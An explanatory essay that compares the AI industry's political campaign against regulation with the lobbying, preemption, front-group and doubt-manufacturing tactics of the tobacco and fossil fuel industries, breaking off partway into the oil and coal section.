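# The AI industry's political fight against regulation, compared with tobacco and fossil fuels

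## Counter-mobilization and the list of tactics used for the comparison

Since 2023, parts of the American artificial intelligence industry have built a political operation to resist regulation. Companies and their investors have hired lobbyists, paid for election campaigns and urged Congress to override state AI laws. Some of their allies call the people who want such laws "doomers" or a cult. Critics of the industry compare this to how tobacco companies, from the 1950s, and fossil fuel companies, from the late 1980s, responded to the threat of restrictions and public disapproval. Many in the AI industry reject the comparison, arguing that AI brings large benefits, that much of the feared harm is speculative, and that fifty different sets of state rules would hold back American companies without making anyone safer.

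Counter-mobilization is organized political action by an industry or its allies against a movement that wants to restrict that industry. Here, the movement consists of safety advocates, the people and groups who seek binding rules on AI because of serious or catastrophic risks. Their main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

### Companies, advocates and rule-makers

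OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models. Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that has stakes in many AI start-ups and advocates prominently for them in Washington. These four do not act as a bloc, and Anthropic has supported some binding rules that others opposed, so a statement about "the industry" usually holds for only part of it.

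In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Safety groups like these are small compared with the AI companies, but they have wealthy donors.

States can make their own laws wherever federal law leaves them room. Preemption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. A federal law can set a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. A company that asks for "one national standard" may want either, but stricter state laws survive only under a floor.

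### Why a threatened industry organizes

For most of the postwar period, American business leaders kept their distance from politics, according to Endeavors' *Lobbying America*, an account of the historian Benjamin Waterhouse's work. Some thought politics unseemly, and others left lobbying to public relations specialists. In the 1970s they began to lobby directly and put more money into campaign committees and think tanks. They did so despite unfavorable public opinion; in 1975 three-quarters of Americans approved of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader keeping industry on its toes. In a 1989 history, the political scientist David Vogel concluded from these decades that corporations have the most political power when something threatens their economic power, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary. This makes sense because companies that compete for the same customers have little reason to pool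 money and speak together until one law threatens all of them.

A company that could lose much of its profit to a rule has a strong reason to fight it, while each member of the public may stand to gain too little, or too uncertainly, to act. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, uses this imbalance to explain regulatory capture, in which rules and regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. But it warns lawmakers against regulating in haste, because even a rule that the public demanded may end up serving the largest firms. Both supporters and opponents of regulation can therefore cite the risk of capture.

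Steady funding matters most between crises. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. The gun rights groups depended much less on events that drew public attention. If the same pattern holds for companies, their regular income gives them an advantage over advocates who need a scandal or an accident to raise funds.

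Economic self-interest only partly explains counter-mobilization. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, take up the sociologists' view that a countermovement typically represents economic interests that a new movement challenges. But the American opposition to climate policy they describe was a loose collection of companies, trade associations, think tanks and foundations, and many of its members opposed government intervention on principle. A free-market think tank may take an industry's money and still believe what it publishes, so insincerity is a poor test of whether counter-mobilization is taking place.

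Industries face threats from stigma as well as from legislation. Stigma is public disapproval strong enough to hurt a politician, investor, employee or town that deals with an industry. A delegitimization campaign, called denormalization in tobacco control, is a deliberate effort to attach stigma to an industry. Lobbying does little when a bank will not lend or a graduate will not apply for a job. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, sorts corporate responses to protest into six kinds: ignoring a demand, accepting it, compromising, sidestepping it with good works on another subject, confronting the protesters, and trying to prevent protest by monitoring and even infiltrating their groups. Ignoring a demand often benefits a company, because activists tend to pursue firms that show some willingness to respond, and campaigners can hold managers to any promise they make.

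### Ordinary representation, deception and intimidation

Most corporate politics is lawful and routine. *The Role of Corporate Political Activity in Shaping Organizational Outcomes*, a 2026 literature review, defines it neutrally as deliberate efforts by firms to influence policy, regulation and political processes in their own strategic interest. This includes lobbying, donations and testimony at hearings. Scholars have long disagreed about whether such activity is healthy. Vogel (1987) described two camps in *The new political science of corporate power*. One regards business as an interest group among many, whose influence rises and falls with public opinion and the economy. The other regards it as a kind of private government with access that no rival can match.

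The favourable view is supported by a widely cited 1999 classification in which the management scholars Hillman and Hitt treated corporate politics as an exchange. Companies give policymakers information and support and receive influence in return. Legislators do need to know what a rule would cost and whether anyone could comply with it. In *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014) tried to apply this classification to the tobacco industry's record and found strategies it did not cover.

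The problem of information is acute in AI because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, the developers of frontier models know the most about what those models can do and what risks they carry. That is a good reason to listen to them. The report also draws the lesson from tobacco that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, so someone independent has to verify their claims.

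Representation becomes deception when a company hides who is speaking or what it knows, and intimidation when it makes disagreeing personally riskier. An advertisement that a company signs is representation, even if it exaggerates, but the same text is deception if it comes from a "citizens' alliance" that the company secretly funds. Lobbying and giving to candidates reveal little about whether an industry resembles tobacco in character, because nearly every large industry does both. Hidden funding or a lawsuit meant to silence a critic is stronger evidence of such a resemblance.

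### How company documents became lists of tactics

Outsiders can seldom see how a company plans its politics, but tobacco is a major exception. A few thousand secret industry documents leaked in 1994, and millions more became public in 1998 under the Master Settlement Agreement between the companies and the attorneys general of 46 states (Smith and McDaniel 2016). By 2016 the archive held more than 14 million documents, and over 800 research publications had drawn on it. The policy dystopia model, the subject of Smith and McDaniel's commentary, is the best-known attempt to organize what researchers found.

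In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) coded and grouped the arguments and actions they found in 65 papers from two earlier systematic reviews, one on tobacco taxes and the other on marketing rules. The companies' arguments were versions of one story, that the proposed policy would fail and would bring job losses, smuggling, lawsuits and an overbearing state. The "dystopia" of the title is this predicted future. The companies' actions spread the story and made it credible. They included building coalitions, producing favourable research and suppressing unfavourable research, trying to influence legislators and officials directly, and suing. Companies wanted above all to defeat a measure; failing that, they tried to delay or weaken it. They also tried to prevent future legislation. If a law passed anyway, they worked to overturn or evade it.

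*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) had a narrower focus, on science, but covered more industries. Its 68 sources spanned eight, including tobacco, fossil fuels, pharmaceuticals, alcohol and gambling. It identified five broad strategies for influencing research and its use in policy, divided into 19 narrower strategies and 64 specific practices. The tobacco industry had used all 19 narrower strategies, fossil fuel companies 17 and gambling companies 10. *Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023), a synthesis, extended the policy dystopia approach to alcohol, gambling and ultra-processed food, and found much the same conduct in each.

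One weakness of these lists as a yardstick for AI is that they start from distrust of companies. Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore rejected in advance the assumption that companies deal honestly with governments, and the 2023 synthesis calls corporate political activity a corruption of democracy. That stance is easy to defend for cigarettes, but the listed tactics include predicting job losses and calling the evidence weak, and an industry may be right when it says these things. Matching the AI industry's conduct to a listed tactic therefore doesn't settle who has the better case.

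The other weakness is uneven evidence. Legg and colleagues warn that a gap in their table does not show that an industry refrained from a practice, because covert practices leave few traces and lawsuits have made public many more documents from some industries than from others. Gambling's low count may partly reflect a shortage of documents. AI companies have no equivalent of the tobacco archive, so a comparison will probably miss some of what they do in private.

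### Nine tactics and a test for each

The nine tactics in the table condense this research to the conduct that matters most in a fight over regulation. Each can be present, partial or absent in the AI industry. A tactic is present if AI companies, or groups that they or their investors fund, use it to avert restriction by the same mechanism as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. It is partial if the actor, the mechanism or the purpose doesn't match. It is absent if there is no documented case, which, given the state of the evidence, doesn't establish that it has never happened.

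| Tactic | Definition | Evidence needed for "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting evidence of harm | Funding or publicizing research, or attacking other people's research, so that a harm looks unproven | Industry money or direction behind the research or the attack, and a restriction that it serves to avert |
| Voluntary codes in place of law | Promises of self-regulation that companies offer as a substitute for binding rules | A pledge, and its use as a reason not to legislate |
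| Lobbying | Direct contact with legislators and officials, through staff or hired lobbyists, to stop or change a rule | Industry spending or meetings that concern a particular restriction |
| Campaign money | Donations to candidates and parties, or independent election spending | Industry money for or against candidates because of their position on regulation |
| Preemption | Persuading a higher level of government to bar a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules | Industry support for a measure that would block stricter state or local rules |
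| Front groups | Organizations that speak as independent voices while an industry funds or directs them | Proof of the funding or direction, and the group's work against a restriction |
| Discrediting critics | Attacks on critics' motives, competence or character in place of an answer to their arguments | Such an attack from a company or a group it funds, in a dispute over regulation |
| Legal pressure on critics | Lawsuits, subpoenas or threats of them that make criticism expensive or frightening | A legal step against a critic, and signs that it serves to burden or deter |
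| Laws against those who shun the industry | Anti-boycott laws, which penalize financial firms or contractors for refusing to deal with a named industry | A bill or law that protects AI companies in this way, with industry backing |

Contesting evidence is the hardest of these tactics to judge. Companies fund a great deal of sound research, and *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, a 2025 study, acknowledges that corporate funding has helped many branches of science advance. It also cites the sugar industry, which from 1959 to 1971 funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay, drawing attention away from eating less sugar. That research could have been competent, and only internal documents revealed its purpose. Judging this tactic is harder still with AI, because many of the most serious harms in dispute are forecasts, and an expert can doubt a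 forecast without denying a measured fact.

The purpose of voluntary codes can be similarly unclear. Companies threatened with binding law generally prefer to regulate themselves, which the 2023 synthesis calls "policy substitution". But a code can also be a real concession or an early version of a later statute. Balsiger notes that the same corporate policy may be sidestepping, compromise or full acceptance, depending on what the critics had asked for. A useful test is therefore whether a company cites its own pledge when it argues against a bill.

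Much of the campaign money in the AI dispute passes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC can also act as a front group if its name and advertisements give voters no hint of which industry funds it, so one organization may count under two headings. Ulucanlar and colleagues found the same overlap in their 2023 categories and concluded that some of it was unavoidable because a single corporate action often serves several ends.

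Tobacco industry files show why companies use front groups. Philip Morris wrote in a 1989 document that it would "need to talk in a variety of voices", sometimes as itself, sometimes as independent scientists, and sometimes as the smoker. Ulucanlar and colleagues counted at least 15 organizations that posed as grassroots groups or otherwise fabricated a constituency. They distinguish these from genuine allies, such as shopkeepers who stand to lose sales. An AI start-up founder who opposes a bill because of its compliance costs is likewise a genuine ally, even if a larger company pays for the founder's flight to the hearing.

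Companies in different industries discredit their critics in similar ways. The 2023 synthesis describes companies casting scientists and advocates as incompetent, ideological or fanatical, and themselves as unfairly demonized victims. Harsh criticism of an argument does not count as this tactic, and neither does a true statement about who funds an advocate.

Legal pressure means legal action against people who speak out, as distinct from a suit to strike down a law. Its best-known form is the strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP). As Brulle and Aronczyk explain, these suits burden activists with the cost of a legal defence, so a company can lose in court and still get what it wanted. Companies also have legitimate claims against critics, so the breadth and timing of a demand matter more than the fact that lawyers sent it.

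None of the three lists includes anti-boycott laws, which target those who refuse to do business with an industry. Balsiger describes a related tactic, in which legislators in many US states, under pressure from the agricultural industry, voted to criminalize secretly filming animal abuse on farms. Anti-boycott laws go further because they reach banks and contractors that have not campaigned at all and have only declined to do business. They belong in the comparison because supporters of oil, gas and coal turned to them once stigma had begun to affect investment.

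## Tobacco, 1953 to 2009: which tactic answered which threat

American cigarette companies usually adopted a new political tactic when a new threat appeared, and they kept using the old ones. The table pairs the main threats with the companies' responses.

| Threat | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1953: studies link cigarettes to lung cancer | December 1953 to January 1954: a joint advertisement and an industry research committee | Months at most |
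| From the 1970s: towns and counties restrict smoking | 1980s to mid-1990s: states bar stricter local rules | Often soon after a state's first local ordinances |
| Spring 1998: a Senate bill to raise cigarette prices and regulate tobacco | Spring 1998: an advertising campaign costing about $40 million | None to speak of |
| 2000: "truth" advertisements attack the industry's conduct | February 2002: Lorillard sues the foundation behind them | Two years |
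| Mid-1990s: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moves to regulate tobacco, and the industry's reputation collapses | By 2004: Philip Morris backs federal regulation, which becomes law in 2009 | Up to a decade |

### Cancer studies and industry-funded science

In mid-December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's survival. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, had organized the meeting. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton also attended. According to the firm's memos, cited in PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". By Christmas Eve, Hill & Knowlton's staff were describing the link to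 cancer as "a serious problem of public relations".

Liggett & Myers stayed away because it preferred to ignore the controversy, according to minutes quoted in SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*. The others agreed that no brand would advertise itself as safer than the rest, as The Washington Times (2009) reported from court records. Without that agreement, a company that thought its cigarette was less harmful would have had a commercial reason to say so, which would have conceded that cigarettes were harmful.

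John Hill, who led the firm, had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt 2007) describes how Hill and his staff weighed the industry's options. They rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety as short-sighted. They also distrusted advertising, because people know that advertisers are selling something. Science was seen as impartial, so they decided that the industry should take control of the science of smoking and health. They began looking for scientists who already doubted the link between the two.

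The result appeared on January 4, 1954, as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated audience of 43 million. *TIRC Announced*, a document in the industry archive, reproduces the text of this "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The statement's 14 sponsors, which included growers' and warehouse associations as well as manufacturers, acknowledged that reputable doctors had carried out the experiments on mice then in the news. But they cited "distinguished authorities" as seeing "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They said a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would lead it, advised by others with no interest in the cigarette business; Hill & Knowlton ran the committee.

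The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for much real science, but it produced doubt mainly through its choice of questions. Clarence Cook Little, the first chairman of its scientific advisory board, testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved smoke to be carcinogenic. Little also refused to fund animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. In a 1989 survey of the council's grantees, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health.

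The industry needed only to be able to say that research was under way and the answer was not yet in, so it had no need to corrupt these scientists, most of whom believed that smoking caused serious disease. In 1985, when the research programme was three decades old, R.J. Reynolds ran newspaper and magazine advertisements that cited its funding of independent research and concluded that the controversy over smoking and health "remains an open one".

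Executives acknowledged this in private. Philip Morris's director of research said in 1970, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described a strategy the industry had followed for nearly twenty years, which consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer thought it had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public, who he believed needed other explanations for lung cancer. The two he proposed were that smokers differ from non-smokers in ways that make them ill, and that many factors contribute to the diseases blamed on smoking. Many factors do contribute, so even sound research could serve his purpose.

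The executives' beliefs in 1953 are harder to establish. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many of them expected science to clear cigarettes. But that year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, reported that much of the company's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or patentable material.

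Federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled on this period in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, a racketeering case that the Justice Department brought in 1999. Kessler (2006) found that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, but that the companies had recognized the growing evidence internally and had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to falsely deny it. The claim that there was no proof was therefore most defensible in 1954, and the companies kept making it for decades after it was no longer defensible.

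The tobacco industry kept disputing the evidence against cigarettes after the US Surgeon General's report of January 1964. The report's committee had reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, and attributed a 70 percent increase in smokers' mortality to cigarettes. Four years later, the Tobacco Institute still wrote that nobody had found scientific proof. Philip Morris did not acknowledge the medical consensus on its website until October 1999, and within four months its representatives told the Securities and Exchange Commission that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

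Most Americans came to believe that smoking causes lung cancer before the companies said so. The share who considered it a cause rose from 41 percent in January 1954 to 92 percent in September 1999.

Legal consequences took longer still. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that the manufacturers had taken part in a 50-year conspiracy to deceive the public about the health effects and addictiveness of cigarettes. It held that neither freedom of speech nor the right to petition the government protects fraud. But it accepted that the right to petition covers real attempts to persuade legislators and officials, so the industry's ordinary lobbying stayed lawful. The companies also had to publish corrections, but these were not due on cigarette packs until November 2018 or in shops until 2023, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S.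 Racketeering Verdict*.

### Local smoking bans and state preemption

From the 1970s, evidence that smoke harms bystanders weakened the tobacco companies' political argument that smokers chose the risk, because bystanders such as waiters had not. The industry first responded much as it had in the 1950s, by influencing how the data were collected, interpreted and shared, according to a European Environment Agency historical study of second-hand smoke.

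Companies could also respond to the threat of marketing rules by offering voluntary codes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a study of lessons from tobacco, cites a 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based company. The document showed that the companies knew such codes were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Voluntary codes were of little use against smoking bans, though, because cigarette companies did not run the restaurants and offices where people smoked and so had no behavior of their own to promise to change.

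Tobacco companies also did badly in local politics. Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, observe that the industry found local policy hard to influence and usually had more power at the state level. Part of the reason is probably that a company can keep lobbyists in fifty state capitals much more easily than in thousands of towns, and by 2001, 3,292 municipalities had ordinances restricting smoking. Defeating an ordinance in one town also did little to discourage other towns from proposing their own.

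The industry therefore tried to move the decision to the state capitals. Typically, soon after a town or county adopted or considered the first smoking ordinance in its state, the industry and its allies would introduce a bill in the state legislature. The bill would contain a weak statewide restriction, often with many exemptions, and a clause forbidding local governments to go further. Legislators could then vote for a smoking law that its supporters could present as progress, although in practice it prevented stronger ones.

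The tobacco companies usually left the public argument against smoke-free laws to third parties, who called for equal rules for businesses in different towns, defended the owner's right to set a smoking policy, and warned that restaurants and bars would lose business. Mowery and colleagues report that, in internal documents, the companies worried that strong smoke-free laws would make smoking less socially acceptable and reduce sales.

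Philip Morris also chose its allies carefully when Massachusetts proposed making companies disclose cigarette ingredients. It polled the public to find out which other industries it could most effectively recruit, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*, a study of the company's use of third parties. The company wanted opposition to the proposal to look local and broad.

Counts of preemption laws depend on which laws they include. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, which looked at counties in Tennessee, reports that more than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the 1990s. That figure includes laws that blocked local rules on sales to minors and marketing as well as on smoking. Mowery and colleagues counted only the laws that blocked local smoking restrictions, and found them in 18 states at the end of 2001. Those laws had been in force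 for a median of 10.5 years, and the oldest, Michigan's, for 18.

It is hard to measure how much these laws helped the industry. States with preemption averaged 34.8 local smoking ordinances, compared with 80.8 in other states, but the numbers varied so widely from state to state that the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer indoor workers in preempted states had smoke-free workplaces, a result that narrowly missed significance. The clearest finding was that smokers in those states were less likely to support smoke-free places. Mowery and colleagues suggest that local debates over ordinances help change people's minds, and that preemption prevents those debates. The causation could partly run the other way, because states where smoking is popular may be more likely to pass preemption laws.

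Oregon provides a closer comparison. Its law left existing local smoking ordinances in place but stopped towns from adopting new ones. Nonsmokers who worked in restaurants and bars in towns without an ordinance had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns with one.

Repeal was slow. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal a ban on local smoking restrictions. Eight more states followed by the end of 2011, though North Carolina's repeal covered only some settings. Courts in Kentucky and South Carolina ruled that state statutes did not block local smoke-free laws after all. At the end of 2011, twelve states still barred local restrictions in at least one major setting.

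Colorado repealed its broader tobacco preemption law in 2019, and voters there then approved at least nine local tobacco tax increases, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022). Elsewhere, preemption spread to laws on the minimum age for buying tobacco. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that the number of states preempting local rules through these laws rose from 19 to 26 over about a decade, ending in 2022. A preemption clause is easy to add to a popular bill, and advocates may accept it to get the rest of the bill passed.

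### The advertising campaign against the McCain bill

State preemption of local laws did not protect tobacco companies from Congress. In 1998 Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, sponsored a bill that would have raised cigarette prices and given the FDA power over the companies. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 19 to 1.

Five companies responded with a $40 million advertising campaign, according to the complaint reproduced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-Free Kids Files FEC* (1998). McCain put the figure at $100 million in the Congressional Record (1998), but added "so I am told", and the lower figure is better supported. The advertisements called the bill a tax-and-spend measure that would not stop teenagers from smoking, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad* shows. The companies could make this argument without defending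 cigarettes. The US Chamber of Commerce ran its own advertisements attacking the private lawyers who stood to profit from the legislation, according to California Healthline's *Senate Rejects $1.50 Per Pack Tax Hike*.

The bill died in mid-June, when senators voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short of the 60 needed. Senator Mitch McConnell addressed a closed meeting of Republican senators that day. Campaigners alleged that he told them the industry had promised to advertise in support of senators who voted no, according to the Federal Election Commission's file on their complaint (1998).

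It is unclear how much of the outcome the companies bought. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that the bill's opponents had received, on average, nearly four times as much tobacco money as its supporters. But companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, so the gap doesn't prove that money changed votes. Democracy Now!'s *Tobacco Industry Continues to Thrive* attributed the defeat to hostile conservatives, election-year politics and the advertising, which seems about right. The Senate's rules also helped the companies, which needed only 41 of the 100 senators to block the bill.

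### The 1998 settlement and Lorillard's suit

Five months after defeating the bill, the companies accepted a contract, the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998. It was worth $206 billion to the states and restricted how the companies could market cigarettes. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies' scientific events, recounts that the agreement required the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research to dissolve. The agreement also created and funded the American Legacy Foundation to educate the public about smoking.

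Unlike a statute, a settlement needs the defendant's agreement, and this one limited what the foundation could say. Its education fund could pay for advertising about addictiveness, health effects and social costs, but not for "any personal attack on, or vilification of," any person, company or government agency, as quoted in Tobacco Analysis (2005). This prevented the foundation from using the companies' money for a campaign to delegitimize them.

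The line between the two proved hard to draw. From 2000 the foundation ran television and radio advertisements aimed at young people under the name "truth", and many of them dealt with the industry's conduct. A study of the first two years found that young people exposed to more of the advertisements were less likely to smoke. SHOOT, an advertising trade publication, put the effect at about 300,000 fewer young smokers in 2002. Such research compares places and people with different exposure, so it is weaker evidence of a causal effect than an experiment would be, but the companies still had reason to take the campaign seriously.

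Lorillard, the country's fourth-largest tobacco company, sued the foundation in February 2002. It accused the foundation of "executing a campaign of offensive statements", according to California Healthline's *Lorillard Tobacco Co. Sues Foundation Over ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign*. The foundation had already gone to court in Delaware to try to prevent the suit. Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the foundation in August 2005, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in July 2006 that the advertisements were neither vilification nor personal attacks. The Supreme Court's opinion, by Justice Ridgely (2006), also confirmed that tobacco companies could sue the foundation for breaching the settlement, so the clause remained a threat to later campaigns.

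Losing Lorillard's suit could have shut down the foundation behind the "Truth" campaign, and the case had already hampered the campaign, according to Chief Marketer's *'Truth' Campaign Wins Court Appeal* (2006). Funding cuts had also hurt the campaign, since one stream of tobacco company payments had ended in 2003. The suit is an imperfect example of legal pressure on a critic, because Lorillard was enforcing a contract it had signed and the courts accepted its right to try to enforce it. But the suit also kept the company's most effective critic in litigation for more than four years over advertisements that turned out to be permissible.

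### Philip Morris and the 2009 Act

By the late 1990s, Philip Morris's poor public image was damaging its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. Winning a vote or blocking an ordinance would not undo this damage. The company had strongly opposed FDA regulation of cigarettes, but it now began to argue for it.

Landman published an internal memo in which Mark Berlind, an assistant general counsel at Philip Morris in 1998, recommended that the company seek a new regulatory regime that would preserve the principle that adults may accept the risks of smoking. Philip Morris supported a bill giving the FDA authority over tobacco, which the House of Representatives rejected in 2004. Sponsors reintroduced it the next year, and Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009.

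The largest tobacco company's support for the Act can be read as accommodation. The industry had spent heavily to defeat the McCain bill, which had federal regulation as a central aim. Now its largest company accepted a law that gave the federal government broad authority over cigarettes and their promotion. Even a self-interested company has good reasons to prefer one predictable national system if it expects regulation sooner or later, and health advocates who want a law passed have good reasons to welcome its support.

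On the other reading, Philip Morris was protecting its position. *Compromise or Capitulation*, a 2009 critique, objects that the Act barred states and localities from setting their own standards for tobacco products, except on fire safety. While the industry was blocking federal action on fire-safe cigarettes, states were able to require them only because no federal law stopped them. The critique also points out that the FDA had to consider whether a new rule was technically achievable and whether it might create demand for contraband, which gave companies grounds for years of lawsuits.

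The market leader also stood to gain from limits on advertising and new products, because such limits make it harder for rivals to win its customers. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, its main competitors, opposed the legislation.

Philip Morris could also hope that regulation would improve its reputation. Its own market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005). *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* noted that people might wrongly assume the 2004 bill would give the FDA powers over tobacco as extensive as those it holds over medicines.

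The company's documents support the second reading of its motives, at least regarding its image and its exposure to lawsuits. They are weaker evidence about the law's effects, because a company can back a rule for selfish reasons and still be bound by it. The Act also preempted less than the state laws of the 1990s did. It covered matters such as product standards and labelling, and left states free to tax cigarettes and decide where people could smoke.

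## Oil, gas and coal, 1988 to 2025: from disputing the science to penalizing those who shun the industry

Oil, gas and coal companies first faced a serious threat of restriction in 1988, 35 years after tobacco companies did, and began with much the same tactics. Preemption came later, along with laws aimed at protesters and at banks that would not lend to the industry.

| Threat | Response | Interval |
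|---|---|---|
| Summer 1988: testimony to Congress makes global warming a public issue | June 1989: manufacturers form the Global Climate Coalition | One year |
| December 1997: governments agree on the Kyoto Protocol | April 1998: the American Petroleum Institute drafts a plan to publicize scientific uncertainty | Four months |
| 2016: protesters camp near the route of the Dakota Access Pipeline | May 2017: Oklahoma raises the penalties for trespass at pipelines | About a year |
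| July 2019: Berkeley, California, bans gas connections in new buildings | February 2020: Arizona forbids its cities to do the same | Seven months |
| Early 2010s: divestment campaigns; by 2020, large banks and investors exclude some fossil fuel business | June 2021: Texas penalizes financial firms that boycott energy companies | About a decade after the first campaigns, under two years after the largest firms acted |

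### The Global Climate Coalition

In the summer of 1988, James Hansen, a NASA scientist, warned Congress about global warming. That year, governments also created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence. Businesses had reason to expect binding rules because a recent treaty, the Montreal Protocol, had forced chemical companies to cut substances that damage the ozone layer. The National Association of Manufacturers formed the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 to head off similar requirements for carbon (Brulle 2022, *Advocating inaction*).

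The coalition began with 16 organizations and had 79 two years later. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45 percent of its members on average, and oil and gas only 15 percent. But the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, belonged from the start and represented all the major oil companies. The coalition's recorded spending totaled $8.3 million over its lifetime, about a fifth of what cigarette companies spent on advertisements against the McCain bill in 1998.

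By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, mandatory cuts would hurt the economy, and the United States should not act without developing countries. The first study it commissioned, in July 1989, predicted that a proposed 20 percent cut in emissions would raise households' power costs by 15 percent. Brulle told The Intercept (2022) that the common account of an industry moving from denial to delay is "historically inaccurate", because the industry made economic arguments from the beginning.

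Some of those arguments had merit. Kyoto exempted developing countries from cuts, and the Global Climate Coalition's newsletter *Climate Watch Brief* (1998) cited a federal study that expected carbon dioxide emissions to rise 32 percent by 2010 even if industrial countries complied. The cost forecasts were less fair. Paul Bernstein, a major author of the coalition's economic studies, later acknowledged that they intentionally ignored the costs of failing to act. In 1998 an article that cited one of these studies warned of losses of up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion.

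The coalition also pressed for voluntary measures instead of binding ones. President Clinton's climate plan of October 1993 relied entirely on voluntary measures, and the coalition told the manufacturers' association that it had "played a pivotal role" in that result.

The coalition's scientific argument became much harder to defend in December 1995, when the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate. That month the coalition's own scientists told it in a memo that human-caused warming was established and that virtually all the scientific arguments against it were false. The coalition still joined a public attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the crucial IPCC chapter, accusing him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. Hill & Knowlton had rejected this kind of attack in 1953. The attack on Santer achieved little. The IPCC's chair defended him, governments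 endorsed the report in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October.

The coalition did better in the Senate. It worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on a measure against any treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. The margin suggests many senators needed little persuading. The coalition and several trade associations then backed a $13 million advertising campaign on the theme "It's not global and it won't work."

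The Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in March 2001. In talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June, officials credited Bush's decision partly to "input from you", though they may have been flattering their guests.

By then most of the major oil and car companies had left the coalition, under pressure from shareholder resolutions and an environmental campaign. In 2000 it had reorganized to include only trade associations, which would have let companies take part without being named as members. The coalition disbanded after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

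### The 1991 advertisements and the 1998 plan

In 1991, coal and utility companies appealed directly to the public through the Information Council for the Environment, whose president came from the Southern Company, an electric utility. *Distorting the Debate*, a critical dossier, reproduces the council's internal papers. The council's first listed strategy was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". It budgeted $510,000 for tests in three small media markets. It wanted places that got most of their electricity from coal and were home to a member of one of two important House committees.

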